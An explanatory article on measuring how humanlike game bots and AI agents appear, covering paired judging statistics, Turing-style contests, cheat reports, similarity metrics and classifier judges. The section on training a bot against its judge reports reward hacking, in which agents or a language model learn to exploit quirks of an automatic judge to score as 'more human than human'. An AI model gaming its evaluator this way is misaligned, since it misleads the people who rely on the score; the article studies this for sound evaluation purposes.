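| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| TomAgent (bot) | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT (bot) | 65 | 6 | 9% |

VLS's developers had asked 30 people to compare its play with a human recording on points such as crossing gaps and collecting coins, then adjusted its settings to reduce the differences. WSU-Mario-CAT's developers had trained it mainly to finish levels. It ran to the right almost constantly and ducked for no reason, while the humans occasionally stood still, apparently to think. Shaker and colleagues concluded that an expert's style is easier to imitate than a beginner's, but they had only one of each, and VLS's results didn't differ significantly from either's.

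The share chosen isn't quite a fair score, because it depends on the opponents that a player happened to meet. A bot would do better if the random draw often paired it with WSU-Mario-CAT. The contest's official score has the same flaw, since it only rescales these shares so that they add up to 100%. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength, s, and assumes that

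P(judge picks A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter. In the Mario contest, judges preferred VLS to TomAgent nine times and the reverse five times, so on those choices alone VLS would be 1.8 times as strong. The model also uses indirect comparisons. Suppose judges pick A over B three times in four, and B over C equally often. The strengths of A, B and C are then in the ratio 9:3:1, and the model predicts that judges would pick A over C nine times in ten, even if no judge has compared the two. The prediction can fail if judges attend to different things in different pairs, such as aim in one and movement in another.

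TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, also estimates players' strengths from comparisons, but it updates the estimates after every result. It stores a margin of uncertainty with each estimate, so an organiser can see which players need more comparisons.

All of these scores are relative, so a character can rank first without seeming especially human. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports a study in which 15 people played against three kinds of opponent. Nine of them chose the one that used a language model for planning as the most humanlike, but when they rated the opponents separately, none scored above the neutral point of the scale.

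It helps to include real people among the players, but an overall win rate can still mislead. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports that its best agent won 71% of its video comparisons, while recordings of humans won 74%, and treats the two as comparable. Those rates include comparisons against all the other agents, even poor ones. Suppose judges prefer a human to a certain bot 75% of the time, so the bot clearly fails. If the test also includes eight weak bots that each lose to the first bot 95% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model the human wins 96% of all its comparisons and the first bot wins 87%. The gap looks modest because nearly all the comparisons were easy for both. A pass mark should therefore be based on how often judges pick the bot when it appears next to a human.

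### A navigation agent that passed

Milani and colleagues made that direct comparison for one skill, moving from place to place in a team combat game. Two earlier agents had learned to do this by trial and error. They gained points for getting closer to the goal and 1 point for reaching it, and lost 0.01 points for every step and 1 point for dying. Nothing in this reward encouraged them to move like a person.

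The team noticed that the agents swung the camera around wildly, often ran into walls and were sometimes oddly slow. They then trained a new agent that lost points for turning the camera too sharply, with further penalties of 0.05 for hitting a wall and 0.01 for covering too little ground in a step. They also gave it 14 possible actions instead of 8, adding finer turns so that the smallest was 18 degrees instead of 30. All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds on average, so a difference in skill can't explain the results.

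Crowdworkers each watched six pairs of clips, with each pair showing a human and an agent heading for the same goal. They chose the clip that moved "more like a human would in the real world", explained the choice and said how certain they were. Milani and colleagues recruited 50 judges for each of the older agents and 92 for the new one. The median judge picked the human in five of the six pairs for either of the older agents, but in only three of six for the new one. The team concluded that the new agent had passed.

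They sorted 395 of the explanations by the reasons given. The most common was smoothness of movement, which made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip humanlike and 49% of those for calling it unlike a human. Judges also looked for a sense of purpose and for signs that the character was responding to its surroundings. Accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Making an agent move more smoothly can therefore make it seem more human to some judges and less human to others.

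The judges also interpreted the question differently. The team had asked about the real world because they wanted convincing characters, not to make players think a person was in control. One judge understood it that way, noting that a jump in one of the clips would have badly hurt a real human. Another thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall, as a player does after looking away from the screen. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play games, only 2 were clearly about how people move in reality, and 40 could have been about either. The pass therefore reflects an unknown mixture of player believability and character believability. Milani and colleagues suspect that their earlier questions about gaming experience pushed judges towards thinking about how people play, and they recommend asking about both kinds of believability so that judges notice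 the difference.

### How many judgements a pass needs

Judges who can't tell a bot from a human will pick the human about half the time in a paired test. One rule is to pass a bot if the judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly from 50%, and Milani and colleagues used a version of this. But a difference can fail to be significant either because it is small or because the study is too small to detect it.

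Suppose judges correctly pick the human 55 times out of 100. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50, in either direction, about 37% of the time, so the result isn't significant and the bot passes. If judges are right 550 times out of 1,000, the accuracy is the same, but guessing would produce such a result less than once in 500 studies. The bot now fails, even though it is just as convincing, because the organisers collected more judgements.

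The table shows how well judges can do without the difference from 50% becoming significant at the usual 5% level.

| Judgements | Most correct answers with which the bot still passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 500 | 272 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 531 | 53% |

Under this rule, a bot passes most easily when there are very few judges. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) shows how little a small study can establish. Eight people played a strategy game with bots and then tried to identify them. They were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% "by chance". The paper concludes that on average they couldn't tell the difference, but adds that a larger study might find one. The chance figure also favours the bots. Each player had four bots and three humans to identify, so calling everyone a bot would score 57.1%,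 while labelling four of the seven as bots at random would score only 51% on average.

To show that judges can't tell a bot from a person, the organisers need an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that judges can. Before the study, the organisers choose a margin they consider too small to matter, say 5 percentage points either side of 50%. The bot passes only if the data rule out both an accuracy of 45% or less and an accuracy of 55% or more. The lower limit excludes a bot that seems more human than real people, as MirrorBot may have done in 2012. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy has to fit between the two limits, which is equivalent to testing each limit at the 5% level.

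The number of judgements needed is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 gives the study an 80% chance of success (its power) if the judges are guessing. The 0.25 is the variance of a single guess (0.5 × 0.5), and the 0.05 is the margin. With 860 judgements, the bot passes if the judges are right between about 411 and 449 times.

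The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the margin and on the judges' true accuracy. A margin of 10 points needs only about 215 judgements, but it would allow a bot that judges detect nearly 60% of the time to pass. If the true accuracy is 52%, which most people would consider a very good imitation, it takes about 1,700 judgements to show that it is below 55%. A yes-or-no test needs no fewer judgements. It takes about 430 verdicts on bots and 430 on humans to show that the two groups' rates of "human" verdicts differ by less than 10 points, which is equivalent to an accuracy within 5 points of chance.

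Few studies of game characters come near these numbers. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a study from outside games, comes close but falls short. It tested a language model trained to write as particular people would, by asking judges to choose between the model's text and the real person's. In one of two settings, judges picked the model 50% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. If the judgements were independent, this result would just satisfy the equivalence test with a 5-point margin. But an interval that wide implies only about 370 judgements, and with that few, even a perfect imitation would pass only about one time in five, because the result has to be almost exactly 50%.

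The judgements probably weren't independent either, since about six people judged each simulated person. The same problem arises whenever one judge gives several verdicts. A judge who believes that machines move smoothly will probably repeat the same mistake, so the sixth verdict adds less information than the first. If each judge gives m verdicts and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

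1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each judge makes six judgements, and judgements by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 860 to 1,290, which requires 215 judges. Milani and colleagues had 92 judges and 552 judgements for their new agent.

Their pass rule has another weakness. They calculated the share of correct answers for each judge, took the median, and passed the agent if the median's 95% confidence interval included 0.5. The interval for the new agent ran from 0.50 to 0.50, but this overstates the precision, because with six pairs a judge can only score 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on. If every judge had a true accuracy of 57%, the most likely median would still be three out of six, and recruiting more judges would only make the agent more likely to pass. The agent also passed when the team used random groups of 50 judges instead of all 92, but a smaller group makes passing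 easier. The evidence that the older agents failed and that the new agent improved on them is convincing, but how closely the new agent matches a person remains uncertain.

The clips are also a sample. All the judges of the new agent saw the same six pairs, so one lucky or clumsy run could affect every judge's score. *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026) has the same limitation. Fifty people rated videos of a humanoid robot on a scale from −10 (AI in control) to 10 (human in control), producing up to 400 ratings of only eight videos, some about five seconds long. Recruiting more judges would measure opinion about those eight videos more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the AI behaves the rest of the time. An organiser collecting 1,000 judgements would usually learn more by spreading them over 200 clips than over six.

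## How judging changes the way people play, and what to do about it

Judges who play in the match they are judging can affect it, unlike viewers of a recording. When organisers ask players to look for bots, some stop trying to win and start testing each other. Schrum and colleagues, whose bot took part in the 2010 BotPrize, noticed that judges would shoot and miss, or run away and wait, because they expected a reaction. Others watched from rooftops or through a sniper's scope. According to Togelius and colleagues, some players in that contest concentrated on judging and others on the fight. Some judges complained that the result was neither a real game nor a proper experiment.

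A developer wants to know how a bot seems to people who are just playing, but a bot that responds well to strange tests may do better in a contest than in the finished game. MirrorBot, for example, relied on meeting people who behaved like judges. Human players may also get lower scores, because stopping a fight to study an opponent is odd behavior in a deathmatch.

*Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (Even, Bosser and Buche, 2021) describes three experiments on this problem, all using Unreal Tournament 2004, the game used in the BotPrize competition.

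### Hiding the purpose

The first experiment was designed to keep players from realising that they were judges. The players, 16 students at an engineering school, were told only that the experiment was about video games. Each student played eight one-on-one matches, five against bots and three against other students, and filled in a questionnaire after each match. Eight of its ten questions were about the music, the map and the length of the match. Only two were about the opponent, and one of these asked whether a human or a computer program had been in control. Students had to choose one and then say how certain they were, with no "don't know" option, because people may use it to avoid thinking about the answer.

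The attempt to hide the experiment's purpose didn't work. Eleven of the 16 students guessed that it was about their opponents, and five said they had changed the way they played. Even and colleagues suspect that engineering students pay unusual attention to a game's AI. Asking the same question about the opponent after every match probably also gave students a strong hint. An organiser could ask it only once, after the last match, but would then get far fewer answers and have to rely on people's memories.

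The five students' answers are the most direct evidence from these experiments that judging changes play, but they are fairly weak evidence. They depend on people noticing and admitting a change in their own behaviour, and no comparison group played the same matches without the questionnaire.

### Who judges well

In the second experiment, Even and colleagues no longer kept the judging secret, and they looked at whether some people judge better than others. They held a contest at a French AI conference, where 60 researchers each played three finalist bots and one other researcher. The team told the judges to play normally but didn't say how many of their opponents would be bots.

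The contest's scores rose with each "human" verdict and fell with each "bot" verdict. Converted to percentages, they show that about 69% of the verdicts on people were "human", compared with about 40% for the winning bot, A Human Guy, and about 33% for AOP, which came third.

Matches had to last more than three minutes, because some bots in the qualifying rounds were convincing until then but afterwards started going back and forth, always taking the same path or repeating the same attack. A 20-second video clip would never show this. In earlier trials, matches that ended after five kills had lasted only two and a half minutes on average, so Even and colleagues raised the limit to ten kills, with a maximum of five minutes. They counted both players' kills together. If a match instead ended when one player reached ten, it could take anywhere from ten to 19 kills, and some judges would see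 much more of their opponent than others.

Match length still varied between the four maps. One was a single room around a deep pit, with almost nowhere to hide, so players mostly fought at close range. The bots also seemed more human on some maps than on others. Even and colleagues treat this as a real effect, but differences that large would arise about 9% of the time if the map had no effect. The result doesn't prove that the map matters, but it is a good enough reason to test a bot on several maps.

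Ten judges identified all four opponents correctly, and ten got at least three wrong. The best judges tended to play shooters and action games, while the worst preferred games with little or no fighting, such as sports and racing games. The best were also used to more varied opponents. Nine of them played against people in the same room, seven against strangers online and six against bots, compared with four of the worst ten for each. They also tended to play more often, but only the link between accuracy and type of game was statistically significant. Regular shooter players know that jumping makes someone harder to hit in the head, but some judges who had never played a shooter were surprised that opponents jumped when there was nothing to jump over.

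Four matches are too few to tell a good judge from a lucky one. If all 60 judges had about a 65% chance of being right in each match, we would expect about 11 to get everything right and about 8 to get at least three wrong. In fact, there were ten in each group. The result for type of game suggests that some of the difference between judges was real, but several of the "best" may have been lucky. The mix of opponents also distorted the ranking. Three of the four were bots, so a judge who called everyone a bot would have got three right, while one who called everyone human would have been among the worst.

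An organiser can reduce both problems by testing judges beforehand on more examples, including many human players. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), which used chess, 14 candidates reviewed 20 recorded game segments. Ten segments had a bot on one side, and ten had humans on both sides, to catch candidates who tend to mistake humans for bots. The researchers kept the 12 candidates who judged at least 14 segments correctly. But the description suggests that only the human-only segments offered "neither" as an answer. If so, a candidate who chose "neither" whenever it was offered and guessed on the other ten segments would have a more than 80% chance of passing.

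Even and colleagues recommend including judges of different levels, which makes sense because a bot made for casual players has to convince casual players.

### Reporting cheaters instead of judging bots

In the third experiment, nobody had to judge during play whether an opponent was a bot. Many online games let players report each other for cheating or abuse, and Even and colleagues reasoned that players would report less believable bots more often. They added a reporting form to the game, with options such as automatic aiming, increased resistance to damage and using bots. They told 17 volunteers that the experiment was about reporting forms and that some players might have access to a cheat, although nobody did. The story was meant to encourage people to use the form, but it also gave them a reason to be suspicious of each other.

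Ten of the volunteers played against one human and two bots, A Human Guy and AOP. The other seven, the control group, played only against humans. In the matches with bots, 85% of the reports were about bots, but two of every three opponents were bots, so random reporting would have produced about 67%. Even and colleagues say that players reported bots five times more often than humans. Per opponent, the ratio is about three to one. The difference is probably real, although it comes from only about 27 reports by ten people.

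What the reports measure is less clear. Players who faced two bots guessed, on average, 0.6 bots, while the control group, who faced none, guessed 0.7. People were apparently reporting bots without realising how many there were. Players reported A Human Guy most often for automatic aiming, so the reports may partly measure suspiciously good shooting. A bot that keeps getting stuck in corners doesn't look much like a cheater, so it might get few reports.

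Players who made more reports also rated the bots as less believable, with a correlation of −0.69, which Even and colleagues found encouraging. But the correlation was −0.74 in the control group, which had no bots to rate, so suspicious people may just report more and give lower ratings.

The ranking of the two bots also reversed. A Human Guy, a mirroring bot, had beaten AOP at the conference, but players in this experiment reported it twice as often as AOP, an average of 1.4 times each compared with 0.7. Even and colleagues think that judges at the conference may have mistaken its copying for another judge at work, or for an attempt to communicate, whereas AOP's makers had designed it to play the game normally. If they are right, a bot can win because its behaviour suits a contest, and a developer who picks the winner may be picking the worse bot for the game.

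The result is only weak evidence for this, because a difference that large in the number of reports would arise by chance about one time in five. The contest result is uncertain too. A Human Guy led AOP by only about 7 percentage points, with about 60 verdicts on each. The experiments also used different players and kinds of match, so something other than the judging could have reversed the order.

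A decisive repeat would randomly assign people from one pool either to judge their opponents or just to play, against the same bots on the same maps. It would measure believability the same way for both groups, for example by having outside viewers rate recordings of the bots without knowing which group each recording came from. The organisers would then test whether the gap in believability between the two bots was different when players were judging.

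Detecting the difference in verdicts would also take many more people than detecting the difference in reports. If the true differences are as large as the observed ones, the organisers would need about 30 players for an 80% chance of a significant result in reports. For the same chance with the 7-point difference in verdicts, they would need about 740 judges who each met both bots.

### What player reports are worth

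Companies that run online games get far more reports about players than any experiment could collect, and some use them mainly to decide whom to investigate. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes a system that Valve programmer John McDonald presented in 2018. When someone reported a player of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, other players watched a replay and acted as jurors. They convicted only 15% to 30% of reported players.

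Valve also trained a detector called VACnet on the jurors' verdicts. It analysed how a player's aim moved just before and after each of 140 shots, and estimated how likely jurors were to convict. Jurors convicted 80% to 95% of the players VACnet sent them. That rate doesn't show that VACnet was better at recognising cheaters in general, because it could send only the clearest cases, and the rate doesn't count the cheaters it missed. McDonald said that subtle cheats were still difficult.

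For the same game, Zhang, Sun and colleagues built a detector that imitates expert reviewers more closely (*Identify As A Human Does*, 2024). It combines a player's actions over time with their statistics and checks whether their skills are consistent with each other. For example, a player who moves like a beginner but aims superbly is suspicious. The design requires staff to confirm each ban. The detector found up to 84% of cheaters and reached up to 80% accuracy, but only about a tenth of the players in the data were cheaters, so a program that cleared everybody would be about 89% accurate on the whole data set.

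The rarity of cheaters also explains why so many reports are wrong. Suppose a player reports half of the bots he meets and 1% of the humans. If two thirds of his opponents are bots, as in the third experiment, 99% of his reports will be right. If only one opponent in 400 is a bot, 11% will be right, even though he is just as good at recognising them.

Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, found a similar imbalance in reports of cheating software. An engineer on its anti-cheat team, who writes as mirageofpenguins, said in */dev* that players reported cheating software in 4.5% of ranked matches, while an average player met a cheater in about one match in 500. Matches with a report therefore outnumbered matches with a cheater by more than 20 to 1.

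Higher-ranked players' reports were right more often, but lower-ranked players reported a larger share of the cheaters they met, partly because they reported so many people. Honest players who chose Xerath, a character popular with cheaters, were often accused of cheating. Some cheaters were very good at spotting other cheaters.

Some people also report other players out of spite. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19 others. Most gave public-spirited reasons, such as making the game better for everyone, but several interviewees admitted reporting players who may not have deserved it. One had reported people "for fun, if I lost or something". Unfair reports are easy to make because reporting usually takes only a few clicks.

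Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, studied more than 10 million *League of Legends* reports of abuse and sabotage, not cheating. The accused player had usually been on the losing team, which could be because defeat made players spiteful or because sabotage and abuse cause defeats. When someone wrote "report" in the chat that both teams could see, the odds that opponents would report a player for sabotaging their own team were 16 times higher, although worse behaviour could explain both the request and the reports. Juries of experienced players pardoned 14% to 19% of the accused, depending on the region, even though a case reached them only after hundreds of reports. They pardoned players from losing teams less often than players from winning teams, which they probably wouldn't have done if most complaints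 after a defeat were just spite.

A large number of reports doesn't prove that a player is cheating. Chamberlain wrote in *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* that Riot reviewed players with 20 reports and banned only 60% of them, and that only 53% of the cheaters it banned had been reported beforehand. Riot counted how many different people had reported a player and in how many matches, which makes it harder for one angry opponent to get someone banned.

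The number of reports also depends on how often people meet a player. *League of Legends* has bots that play matches to raise an account's level. Reports of them fell sharply while their numbers stayed the same, because Riot targeted the bots that people were likely to meet. Most of the others played in teams of five against the game's own AI, where nobody saw them.

Unlike an anti-cheat team, a developer using reports to test a bot's believability knows which players are bots. The developer can therefore compare the number of reports the bot gets per match with the rate for humans of similar skill who play against the same people.

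## Measuring human-likeness automatically

A panel of human judges is too slow for everyday development. Programmers may change a bot several times a day, and any change can make it look more or less human. Showing that a single version is about as convincing as a person can take more than 800 judgements, and a program that tunes a bot's settings may try thousands of versions. Developers therefore want a proxy that a computer can calculate overnight, but it is difficult to find one that agrees with human judges.

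### Comparing how people and bots turn

One approach is to measure a habit of human players and check whether the bot shares it. *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games* (Tencé and Buche, 2010) describes a four-step procedure. First, the developer chooses a "signature", a list of numbers that describes some aspect of how a player behaves, and a way to measure the distance between two signatures. Second, the developer records people playing and calculates their signatures. Third, the developer does the same for the bot under the same conditions, and fourth, calculates the distance between the bot's signature and the people's. A new version of the bot needs only the last two steps, so the people have to play only once.

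Tencé and Buche tried this in Unreal Tournament 2004. Their software measured how much a player's direction of movement had changed eight times a second, and sorted the angles into 20 bins covering a full circle. The share of measurements in each bin made up one signature. A second signature used the angle between a player's direction of movement and their aim. Six people played each other for 20 minutes, because the signatures took 15 to 20 minutes to settle. Eight bots with different skill settings then played among themselves. Tencé and Buche kept the groups apart so that the human signatures wouldn't include people's reactions to unconvincing bots.

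The obvious way to compare two signatures is to subtract one from the other, bin by bin, but this ignores which bins are close together. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Size of turn | Human | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 30° | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 60° | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90° | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Bin by bin, the bots are equally far from the human, since each has 20 points too few in one bin and 20 too many in another. But Bot A only makes some gentle turns where the human goes straight, while Bot B makes right-angled turns that the human never makes. The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It treats each signature as a row of piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it has to move. For Bot A, 20% of the earth moves 30°, so the distance is 0.2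 × 30° = 6°. For Bot B, the same amount moves 90°, and the distance is 18°. When the bins lie in a line, there is a shortcut:

EMD = w × Σ |H_k − B_k|

Here w is the width of a bin, and H_k and B_k are the shares of the human's and the bot's turns that fall in bin k or an earlier one. For Bot B this gives 30° × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 18° again. On a full circle the earth can also be moved the other way round, so a computer has to search for the plan with the least total movement.

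The choice of distance changed Tencé and Buche's result. They first used a standard statistical method that treats the bins as unrelated, and could separate all the people from all the bots with a straight line. With the earth mover's distance, the people and the bots were much more mixed. Tencé and Buche suggest that the bots moved like people overall but lacked the restrictions that a keyboard imposes. Nobody judged the bots by eye, so we can't know from this experiment which result is closer to human opinion.

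A signature of this kind also ignores the order of events. A bot could make the same mix of turns as a human, but in a random order, jerking about the map, and still get a perfect score. Yuda and colleagues kept some of the order in their fighting game by counting every sequence of three consecutive actions. They compared the counts on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). Another problem is that people differ from each other. In this study, the game's AI had an average similarity of 0.46 to the four human players, slightly higher than the 0.44 that one of those humans averaged with the other three.

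A useful score therefore has to allow for how much humans vary. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*, whose agents controlled a simulated robot hand, does this with the formula

score = 1 − (d_agent − d_human) / (d_random − d_human)

where d_agent is the agent's distance from human recordings, d_human is the distance between human recordings, and d_random is the distance for an agent that acts at random. An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the humans as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no closer than random behaviour. One of the distances also preserves order, because it lines up two recordings by stretching or compressing them in time before it compares them.

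### Checking the distances against human rankings

In the robot-hand study, 19 people also compared each agent with a human on four tasks, which gave 76 judgements per agent. The three agents built from short pieces of human movement scored between 0.56 and 0.63 on the time-stretching distance (applied to positions), and people mistook them for the human 32% to 39% of the time. The other four scored between −0.49 and 0.21, and people mistook them for the human 13% to 24% of the time. The first group therefore did better on both the distance and the human judgements. The order within each group differed between the two, but 76 judgements per agent are too few to settle differences that small.

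The agreement may also come partly from how the clips were selected. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), a successor that closely follows the same protocol, ranked each agent's 25 recordings by a score combining task success and human-likeness. Its 22 evaluators saw clips only from the top five, so their judgments can't show whether the lower-ranked recordings deserved their scores.

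In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024), Durst, Xie and colleagues trained a bot called MLMove on 123 hours of professional play in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Every 125 milliseconds, a neural network chose how each player should move, while ordinary rules handled aiming and shooting. They compared MLMove with RuleMove, which a skilled player had spent months scripting, and with GameBot, the bot that came with the game. Each bot played 1,430 rounds against copies of itself, five times over. The researchers then used the earth mover's distance to compare the results with professional play from the same starting conditions.

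For the human test, 15 evaluators ranked videos of the three bots and of real players in eight rounds, producing 120 rankings. The real players came first. The table shows each bot's distance from human play (lower is closer) and how the evaluators ranked it.

| | MLMove | RuleMove | GameBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where players went | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where players made kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
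| How long players survived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Evaluators' ranking of the bots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The two measures of location ranked the bots in the same order as the evaluators did, but survival time did not. GameBot's survival times were by far the closest to human ones, yet the evaluators rated it the least human of the three and said it made illogical decisions. Evidently, a bot can survive about as long as a person for quite different reasons. MLMove did worse on this measure because many of its players survived the full 40 seconds, which Durst and colleagues attribute to cautious play in the training data.

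Durst and colleagues say that their measures correlate with human judgement. Some do, but three bots can be ranked in only six ways, so even a meaningless measure would match the evaluators' order one time in six. A developer who had relied only on survival time would have chosen the worst bot.

Expert evaluators also noticed faults that the distances don't measure, complaining that MLMove's players jittered back and forth and rechecked areas they had already cleared. A map of where players spent their time over more than a thousand rounds barely changes if someone steps back and then forward. Durst and colleagues also counted some more specific behaviours, such as how often attackers approached from several directions at once. MLMove's counts typically differed from the human ones by 27%, compared with 55% for RuleMove and 58% for GameBot. Such counts are more informative, but an expert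 has to define each one for each map.

The human ranking also has limits. Evaluators watched from above and could see players through walls, which shows teamwork well but isn't how an opponent sees a bot. Durst and colleagues also had experts play with and against the bots, but the experts were too engrossed in the game to assess anyone's movement.

### Classifiers that learn to tell people from bots

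A developer can avoid choosing the measurements by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, did this for the two older navigation agents that Milani and colleagues later improved on. They took 100 recordings of four people and 198 recordings of agents, and labelled each one as human or agent. They didn't train the classifier on human opinions, because those are expensive to collect.

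Devlin and colleagues built six classifiers, which differed mainly in their input. Two received only the character's position at each moment, and two received the video frames. One received a single picture of the whole route from above, and the last received a "bar code", made by squeezing each frame into a line of colours and stacking the lines. They then tested the classifiers on different people and on separately saved versions of the agents. Sixty human judges had already compared the same videos in pairs.

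On the 12 pairs that showed a person and an agent, the two classifiers that used positions picked the person 85% of the time, averaged over five training runs. The other four did so between 58% and 77% of the time. In each pair, most judges had picked the person, so the best classifiers agreed with the majority 85% of the time.

The other eight pairs showed two agents, one of which also received a rough image of its surroundings. Judges chose that agent as more human 78% of the time in one group and 62% in the other. The classifiers agreed with the majority of judges on only 23% to 53% of these pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Eight pairs are very few, but there is no sign that the classifiers could tell which agent judges would find more human. Developers need this comparison because they already know that their bot isn't human and want to find out whether a new version is more convincing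 than the last one.

The likely reason is that a classifier can use any difference between its two groups, whether or not people notice it. The best classifiers relied on exact coordinates, which the judges never saw. Recordings can also contain accidental clues. In Devlin and colleagues' study, people had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end, and the researchers cut the last one to three seconds. Otherwise, a classifier could have become very accurate by detecting the pause, without learning anything about navigation.

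Later classifiers use much more data. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network on 93,195 matches of a turn-based tactical game. The network received up to 250 recent states of a match, including maps of obstacles and soldiers, and running totals such as damage to a player's own side. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its verdicts that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that used 20 summary numbers. Some of the improvement may come from the extra data, since the earlier model was trained on only 800 matches.

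The 0.92 also averages the scores for people and for bots, and bots were much more common. The network identified 81% of the human players, and 87% of its "human" verdicts were right, for an F1 score of about 0.84 on humans. It learned from whether each player was actually a person or a bot, so these figures don't show whether it would agree with human judges about which of two bots is more convincing.

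Classifiers can also use how someone reaches an answer. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) describes one trained on data from 97 people and eight AI models. Leading AI agents passed as human in at most 20% of runs, while Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, passed in 44%. But Centaur doesn't appear to have been among the eight models, so it may have done better partly because the classifier hadn't been trained on anything like it.

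### Training a bot against its judge

Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that developers improve their bots until the network classifies them as human, then retrain the network and repeat the process. Devlin and colleagues advise against going further and using a classifier's score directly as the reward for training an agent. Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. If the classifier had learned to associate a pause at the end of a recording with human players, standing still at the end would be the quickest way to raise the score, so the agent would learn to do that. Its navigation would stay as odd as before, and people watching would find it no more convincing.

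*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the work on language models that write as particular people would, uses this kind of training anyway, with precautions. For each reply, the model being trained writes four versions. A second language model acts as the judge. It sees the person's earlier messages, the real reply and one of the model's versions, and gives a score, s, from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the model's version is). The reward is

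r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. There is also a penalty for replies of the wrong length.

The formula treats every score above 5 as a 5. In early experiments without this cap, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as much more human than the real ones, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploiting the judge. The cap removes the incentive to score above 5, but the model still gains by writing replies that seem slightly more human than the real ones. A score of 4, which means that the judge can't decide, earns 0.5, while a score of 5 earns 0.67.

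The researchers then tested the result with a different language model as the judge and with 360 people. For each model and data set, the people made 600 choices between real and generated replies. The table shows how often they picked the generated reply.

| Training | Chat conversations | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for matching the real reply's content | 50% | 52% |
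| Then rewarded for fooling the judge | 57% | 50% |

The automatic judge rated the model trained to fool a judge as the most human on both data sets. People agreed about the chat conversations, but on Reddit they found that model no more human than the one rewarded for matching content, though both beat plain imitation. So a good part of the improvement was real, but the automatic judge overstated it.

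The 57% has a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 62%, so people slightly but detectably preferred the generated replies to the real ones. This is the "more human than human" result that the cap was meant to discourage, here with human judges. The model may have learned what a typical message from that person looks like, whereas the person's real messages are sometimes untypical.

The researchers also compared the automatic judge with majority votes of about six people. The judge was usually at least as good at finding the real reply, which they take as support for using it in place of people. That makes sense for detecting machines, but a developer who wants to know what players will believe needs a judge that makes the same mistakes as players. A more accurate judge will reject bots that would have fooled them.

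Measuring similarity instead of training a judge doesn't solve the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that leading language models scored higher than its own, much smaller models on similarity to users' writing style, but a judge was slightly worse at telling the best of the small models from people. It was right about 89% of the time for that model, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 5.

Before relying on a proxy for human-likeness, a developer can ask people to compare pairs of versions of the same bot, including some that differ only slightly, and check how often the proxy's choices match theirs. The developer needs to repeat this check after any training that used the proxy as a reward, because that training selects versions that score well on the proxy, and its choices may no longer match people's even if they did for the old versions.

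## Playtesting for apparent intelligence and enjoyment

A character can resemble a human by every measure and still be dull to fight. Developers use playtests to find out whether people enjoy a character and whether they think it is clever. Bungie, the studio that made *Halo*, relied heavily on playtests, and two of its developers gave a conference talk in 2002 about what they had learned from them.

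### Weak enemies look stupid

For each playtest, Bungie brought in 25 to 35 people who had never played the game and weren't devoted gamers. They played for an hour and then filled in a survey while their impressions were fresh. The designers watched the sessions, which made it hard for them to ignore bad news. In one early playtest, more than half of the players asked to stop and go home.

Newcomers were sensible testers because the developers knew every enemy's habits and could no longer see the enemies as a new player would. But an hour of testing with newcomers only shows their first impressions.

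Butcher and Griesemer, in *The Illusion of Intelligence*, compared the survey answers from a playtest with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |

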